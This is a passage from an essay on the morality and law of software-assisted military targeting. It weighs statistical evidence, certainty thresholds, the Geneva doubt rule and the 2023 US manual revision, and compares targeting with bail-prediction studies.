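By this test, a targeting score can combine individual and statistical evidence. An intercepted call in which a man orders a rocket launch is individual evidence, because he made the call as a commander. His age, sex and district are statistical evidence, like the number of gatecrashers, because they show only how common fighters are among people like him. Frequent changes of phone are individual evidence only if he was avoiding surveillance, because then his membership caused them. The software does not record why he changed phones, so an analyst has to know which facts raised his score and then find out why they are true of him.

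A sceptic can reply that Thomson's distinction matters less than accuracy. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 men in a district are fighters, and an informant correctly identifies 80 per cent of fighters and 80 per cent of civilians. The informant would name 80 fighters and 180 civilians as fighters, so a man he named would have only a 31 per cent chance of being one, even though the evidence is about that man personally. A statistical score that was right 95 per cent of the time would lead to far fewer wrongful killings. Individual evidence is therefore not enough by itself, and it would be perverse to prefer a poor informant to a very good score.

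But relying on the score alone can also leave civilians with no way to keep themselves safe. A civilian can usually avoid doing what an informant might report, such as carrying a rifle for a militia. He cannot avoid being 25, living where fighters live or having a phone number that someone else once used, yet these facts may be enough to get him killed.

Strong evidence that a person is a threat does not make him liable to be killed, in the sense philosophers give the term. A person is liable if he has lost his right not to be killed, typically because he is responsible for an unjust threat. *Risky Killing* (Lazar 2017) describes a demolition worker, Allie, who hears on the radio that a sniper is shooting into a crowd from a building she is about to blow up. Through a telescope she sees Bruce, who seems to be aiming a rifle. She is 99 per cent sure that he is the sniper and destroys the building,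 but he was holding a camera with a long lens. Allie has good reasons for what she does, but on Lazar's account she still violates Bruce's right to life.

Some philosophers think that liability depends partly on the evidence available to the attacker, so a man who points a realistic toy gun at someone may lose some protection even though the gun is harmless. That reasoning does not extend easily to a man whose score is high because other people with similar phone records were fighters, since he has done nothing to create the impression that he is one. A score cannot make a man liable, though it can give an officer reason to believe that he is.

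### How certain an attacker must be

If a score can only support a belief, the army still has to decide how strong that belief must be before it kills someone. Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is a more serious wrong the more likely the victim's innocence was from the killer's point of view. In a second version of the sniper case, Allie has no telescope and thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that Bruce is the sniper. She kills him in both versions, but Lazar thinks she wrongs him more in the second.

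He gives two reasons. The first is respect. The risk that people accept shows how little weight they give to an innocent life. An officer who strikes a man with a 10 per cent chance of being a civilian treats a civilian's life as worth at most nine times the gain from killing a fighter. At 50 per cent, the officer treats it as worth no more than that gain. The second reason is security. A person is secure only if others would avoid killing him in a range of situations, not just the actual one. Someone who will strike at a 50 per cent risk of killing a civilian endangers him in many more situations than someone who will strike only at a 1 per cent risk.

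This view gives a reason to look beyond a list's average precision. An army might have two lists of 100 people, each including 10 civilians. On the first, every person has a 10 per cent chance of being a civilian. On the second, 80 people are certainly fighters and the other 20 each have a 50 per cent chance of being civilians. Attacking everyone on either list kills 10 civilians. On Lazar's view, the second attack is worse because the civilians it kills were targeted on much weaker evidence. Their deaths are also easier to avoid, since the army could spare all 10 civilians by removing 20 names.

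Lazar argues that the extra risk makes the killing itself worse, not just the attacker more blameworthy, because a person can do wrong without being to blame. If someone had secretly drugged Allie and made her reckless, she might be blameless, but she would still have wronged Bruce as seriously. Lazar judges the risk by the probability the killer sincerely believes, so an officer who honestly thinks a list is 95 per cent correct does a lesser wrong than one who knows that someone has lowered the threshold and strikes anyway. The army does not have the same excuse if it knew about the change and did not tell the officer.

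In a later paper, *In dubious battle* (2018), Lazar rejects a fixed threshold of certainty, such as the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. He prefers to build moral rules about killing into decision theory, which weighs possible outcomes by their probability.

The legal philosopher Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, thinks there must be a minimum level of certainty for deliberately killing someone. He criticises a "balancing approach", common among states and military lawyers, in which the required certainty depends only on the military and humanitarian consequences of a mistake. If a commander considers a missed fighter four times as bad as a dead civilian, a formula that sets the threshold by weighing these two mistakes allows a strike on anyone with more than a 20 per cent chance of being a fighter. The army could then deliberately kill a man who is probably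 a civilian.

Haque would forbid this whatever the consequences. He requires an attacker to at least reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. Schmitt and Schauss explain that, under his test, evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh evidence to the contrary and be substantial enough to justify any belief at all. A single ambiguous phone record could fail the second condition even if nothing contradicted it. Above this minimum, the required certainty depends on the situation. A reasonable belief may be enough to attack an insurgent leader if the army cannot wait for better evidence, while attacking someone who does minor office work for the group might require near certainty.

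Haque holds that most targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat require conclusive reason to believe that they are combatants. If the reports about Lavender are accurate, many of its targets were junior men whom the army attacked at home after checking their sex, with a known error rate of about 10 per cent. Such grounds would fall well short of his standard.

*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, proposes a lower threshold, the preponderance of the evidence, under which the person must be more likely than not to be a combatant. It argues that relying on beliefs causes difficulties. It also argues that this threshold already accounts for the difference between killing and letting die, so raising it because of that difference would count the difference twice. It adds that combatants have special duties to one another. But the rodeo problem also arises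 under this standard. An army that attacked 100 people who each had a 51 per cent chance of being fighters would meet the standard every time and kill about 49 civilians.

The law professor Geoffrey Corn takes his standards from police law. Corn, in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, starts from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, under which police need more evidence for a more serious intrusion. Schmitt and Schauss summarise the levels he proposes for attacks:

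| Target | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers and military equipment | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects that normally have a civilian use | Probable cause |
| Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Unconventional targets away from active fighting | Something like clear and convincing proof |

The scheme works best when the type of target is obvious. A tank is plainly military, so a soldier needs little further evidence, but the type of target is in doubt when a man wears no uniform. An officer who accepts the software's classification of him as an enemy fighter, and then applies the low standard of evidence for enemy fighters, has skipped the hardest question, which is whether the man is a fighter at all.

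### The rule of doubt

Under Article 50 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian", but the article does not specify how much doubt is enough for the rule to apply. Schmitt and Schauss describe how governments debated the wording in the 1970s without settling what "doubt" meant. Belgium and Britain proposed protecting a person until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act, but the other delegates did not adopt this.

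A rule that required no doubt at all would make most attacks illegal, and states have never fought that way. Britain applies the rule on doubt only to "substantial doubt" and says it does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. France made a similar reservation about the safety of its forces. A manual on air warfare by legal experts sets the threshold at doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back. Schmitt and Schauss think the amount of doubt allowed depends on the situation, and decline to name a threshold. They say even sceptical states accept, as a minimum, that an army may not attack on speculation.

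Under the ICRC's guidance, an attacker should be as certain as is reasonably possible, given the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. On that view, better surveillance should raise the standard. A patrol under fire may only glimpse a man before it must decide whether to shoot. An army that has tracked his phone for months and can choose when to strike can find out much more, so it has less excuse for acting on a score alone.

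The United States has not joined the protocol and for years rejected the rule. In its *Law of War Manual*, first published in 2015, the Department of Defense denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, arguing that such a presumption would demand unrealistic certainty and encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Haque (2017), in *Misdirected*, called this position "unreasonable and dangerous". The department reversed its position in July 2023. The revised manual instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A footnote adds that this does not bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat, and the department stressed that commanders could still act quickly on good-faith assessments.

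Two professors at the US Military Academy, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, criticised the change the next day in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). They point out that the protocol protects people only when there is doubt, whereas the American text seems to make civilian status the starting point for every attack. They also note that the negotiators deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" in Article 50, and infer that the negotiators wanted something less formal than a legal presumption. But three participants in the negotiations wrote, in a commentary quoted by Schmitt and Schauss, that the new word did not alter the meaning, which weakens that inference.

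A former military legal adviser makes a more practical objection in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns*. Some doubt almost always exists in targeting, and the manual does not specify the degree of certainty needed to overcome the presumption. The rule is therefore of little use to a lawyer who has to advise a commander.

American forces have sometimes adopted clearer standards as policy. In Afghanistan and Iraq they required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that a target was legitimate. For counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, a 2013 policy required near certainty about the target and near certainty that no civilian would die. Neither standard specified a percentage, but near certainty is hard to reconcile with a list known to be wrong about one person in ten.

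Measured error rates make it harder to ignore the doubt rule. An officer who checks one man's file may honestly have no doubt about him. But if the army has sampled its list and found that 10 per cent of the people on it are civilians, it knows there is some doubt about every name until a further check separates the civilians from the legitimate targets. Wolf asks what probability is enough to treat someone as a target but does not give a number. He argues that using a method with an extremely high error rate that human reviewers do not correct may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

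### The cost of leaving a fighter alone

All these standards protect civilians by letting some fighters escape. The best argument for a low threshold is that those fighters may kill soldiers or other civilians. Suppose an army could add 100 names to its list, 40 of them fighters and 60 civilians, and each fighter it left alone would go on to kill two people. Attacking everyone on the list would kill 60 civilians and prevent 80 deaths. Haque's minimum would forbid the attacks, because each man is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, and 20 more people would die, not counting the fighters.

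Haque answers that killing someone is morally worse than failing to save someone. The 60 civilians would die because the army chose to attack them, while the fighters would be responsible for the other deaths. Similarly, a doctor may not kill one patient and use the organs to save two others. The comparison is imperfect because an army also has a duty to defend its own people and does not know which of the 100 men are civilians. But it explains why saving more lives is not enough to justify the attacks.

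The figures in the example also favor the attacker more than real ones are likely to. An army seldom knows how many people a particular man would kill. A cook or a guard in an armed group may never kill anyone, and the group may replace a dead fighter within days. The danger is much clearer when a man is setting up a rocket launcher than when he is asleep at home, so the harm that inaction could allow is a much stronger reason to act on less evidence in the first case.

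The law allows an army to consider military disadvantages, such as delay, when it decides which checks are feasible. Wolf points out that the army may not use the same disadvantages to justify deliberately attacking civilian objects, because the ban on such attacks has no exception for inconvenience. A commander can therefore argue that another drone flight would take too long, but cannot use the delay as a reason to attack people who are probably civilians.

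Soldiers can often reduce the risk to civilians by accepting more risk themselves, for example by moving closer to see whether a man is armed. Haque would require them to take whatever risk is needed to reach the necessary certainty, or else hold their fire. They should then take further precautions unless doing so would increase their own danger substantially more than it reduced the danger to civilians. Under this rule, a soldier should take a closer look if it added a 1 in 1,000 chance that the soldier would die and removed a 1 in 100 chance of killing a civilian, but would not have to if the two figures were reversed. The British and French reservations give more weight to protecting troops, so neither country has clearly accepted this rule.

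Software could reduce the conflict between military aims and civilian safety. A drone that identifies a weapon from a distance may reduce the danger to both soldiers and civilians. Better ranking of suspects could also let an army find more fighters without attacking more civilians. Supporters of court algorithms make the same kind of claim, with figures to support it.

### The bail simulation and the missing military equivalent

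*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known figures. Its bail simulation found up to 24.7 per cent less crime or up to 41.9 per cent fewer people in jail, though a court could not have both in full. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, so the first figure does not mean a quarter fewer robberies or assaults.

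The gain comes from jailing different people. Suppose a court has 100 defendants, of whom 20 have a 60 per cent risk of causing trouble if released and 80 have a 10 per cent risk. The judge jails 10 from each group. The 10 high-risk defendants who are released cause about 6 incidents and the 70 low-risk ones cause about 7, for a total of 13. If a model correctly identified all 20 high-risk defendants, the court could jail them instead, and the 80 low-risk defendants it released would cause about 8 incidents. Alternatively, the court could jail just 12 of the high-risk defendants and still have about 13 incidents. Real judges made a similar mistake. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from every level of risk, rather than the most dangerous of those remaining.

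To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, Kleinberg and colleagues looked at similar people whom lenient judges had released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions. They chose bail because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so the model's task was roughly the same as the judges'. The model's gains remained when they allowed for some other aims judges might have had, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

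Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review later work on the same data that reaches more cautious conclusions. Ashesh Rambachan estimated in 2024 that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with a model's helped where they made such mistakes, but the benefit of replacing all their decisions depended on how one weighed jail against crime. The simulation also assumes that the court follows the model. Real judges often overrule their tools, so the simulation shows how much decisions could improve, which may differ from what a court would gain by giving judges a score.

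Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for targeting, and secrecy is only one reason. A court learns what most released defendants do next, but an army seldom finds out if a man was a fighter, whether or not it attacks him. Armies also send the most urgent cases to particular units instead of assigning suspects at random to strict and lenient commanders, so a difference in results might come from the cases rather than the commanders' decisions.

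Targeting also has no single result to measure. The bail judges had to predict whether a defendant would return to court without a new arrest. A commander has to consider a man's status, the military value of killing him, and the risk to people around him. A simulation would need to put a value on each of these, and a small change in the value of a civilian life could reverse its conclusion. It would also have to predict how the enemy would respond, including whether the group would replace its losses or the dead man's relatives would join it.

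Capture operations offer the nearest substitute for lenient judges. If some units captured the kind of suspects whom others killed, investigators could question the captives, check their stories and estimate how many of the dead had been civilians. The estimate would be reliable only if the captives were similar to the dead, and armies tend to capture people they can reach safely, who may be less dangerous. Even a reliable estimate would measure only how often the army mistook civilians for fighters. Estimating how many lives the strikes had saved would also require knowing what the fighters they killed would otherwise have done.
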